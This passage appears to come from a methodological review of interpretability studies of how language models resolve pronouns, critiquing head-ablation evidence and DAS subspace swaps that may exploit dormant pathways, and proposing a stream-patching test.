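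It is less clear what the heads copy. In the printed example, the technician's pronoun is "he", which also matches the stereotype, so the test doesn't separate binding from stereotype. The heads may also do something more general, such as choosing from the list of options. Removing them while the model answers multiple-choice questions on other subjects would help rule this out.

The evidence for the token-level route is weaker. Trinley and colleagues describe this route as spread over many heads, because they often had to remove dozens to change the accuracy. In OLMo-2-1B, removing 72 heads lowered accuracy by 0.36, from 0.80 to 0.44, but removing 72 random heads lowered it by 0.22. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a single head raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90, which doesn't look like a distributed route. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 21 heads raised it from 0.48 to 0.76.

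The researchers take these increases as a sign that the two routes compete, and that removing the token-level heads lets the model find the right pronoun. But in the printed example for this test, the technician comes last, so the latest pronoun is the right one and heads that repeat it should help the model. The increases show that the removed heads hurt the model on these prompts, but not that they were copying the latest pronoun.

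Trinley and colleagues hypothesize that the binding and stereotype subspaces behave alike because both use the concept-level route. This is reasonable, but the experiments don't connect the subspaces to particular heads.

### Swaps that work for the wrong reason

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) spells out an assumption behind DAS, that the model implements the proposed algorithm if a learned swap reliably produces the predicted outputs. But a swap can also change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

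Suppose the stream is (2, 0) in "she" texts and (−2, 0) in "he" texts, and no later component reads the first number. One component reads the second number and pushes the answer towards "she" when it is positive, but in ordinary texts it is always 0. If we swap only the part along the direction (0.71, 0.71), the stream in a "he" text changes from (−2, 0) to (0, 2), and the model answers "she". This makes the direction seem to carry the pronoun, although the model never uses it that way in ordinary texts. Swapping the whole vector would give (2, 0) and leave the answer unchanged.

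Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described such dormant pathways in 2023. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) reports that they recommend avoiding these pathways by making swaps at bottlenecks such as the residual stream. Trinley and colleagues used the residual stream, but this isn't a complete safeguard.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added pathways to four models, including GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts. Liu and Chen trained DAS to swap "he" and "she" in the residual stream on prompts such as "The king from Paris said that". When the added pathways were easy to detect in individual neurons, most of the effect came from them in 81–100% of the successful swaps.

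So DAS readily uses dormant pathways if they exist, but the experiment doesn't show how common they are in ordinary models. To look for them, Liu and Chen restricted later neurons to the values they normally take when the model gives the same answer. If the answer changed, the swap had depended on unusual activity. This happened in at most 0.8% of successful swaps in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, but in about 30% in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B in one test of subject–verb agreement, where DAS had to avoid the directions the model was known to use. The check can miss pathways that keep each neuron within its normal range, so a low figure doesn't rule out dormant pathways.

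The training objective can also exaggerate a real effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares each learned swap with a swap of the whole vector at the same place. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews, swapping one learned direction just before the output changed the answer's log odds three times as much as swapping the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the example above, swapping along the perpendicular direction (0.71, −0.71) gives (0, −2), which cancels the effect of the first swap.

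Most of the excess came from training with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. The excess largely disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the same method to match the effect of the whole vector. Trinley and colleagues also trained with cross-entropy, and they don't compare their subspace scores with whole-vector swaps.

Their controls address part of the objection. They tested the subspaces on the 20% of cases held out from training, so the scores don't come from memorising individual prompts. The tests across datasets also show that the subspaces can't force an arbitrary answer on every prompt. In Gemma-2-9B, the recency subspace scored 0.99 on one dataset and 0.00 on another. But neither control shows that the model normally uses these subspaces. They compared the heads with random heads but didn't compare the subspaces with random subspaces, and they didn't include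 a control task with arbitrary target words, as Arora and colleagues did.

DAS sometimes fails, so a high score is somewhat informative. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), the same version of the method failed to transfer the carried digit in addition, scoring 1.6% and 12.5% in two models. The subspaces it learned took up about half of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, so a learned subspace needn't be small. Trinley and colleagues don't report the sizes of their subspaces. They acknowledge that a single mechanism they didn't consider might explain the models' behaviour as well as their mixture does.

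Removing the concept-level heads is better evidence about normal use, because it changes the answer without adding anything from another prompt. The evidence for lookbacks is also stronger than the evidence from the pronoun subspaces. Prakash and colleagues got the same answers whether they swapped the whole vector or a learned subspace, and their account correctly predicted "beer", which was not the answer to either story.

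A similar test could look for a pointer in the technician prompt. The original text mentions the technician first, with "they", and the customer second, with "she". A second text could mention the customer first, with "they", and the technician second, with "he". We would copy the stream at the answer position from the second text into the original. The answer should become "he" if the copied stream already contains the pronoun, and "she" if it contains a pointer to the second person. A pointer to the latest pronoun would also give "she", so the test would need a third person to separate binding from recency.
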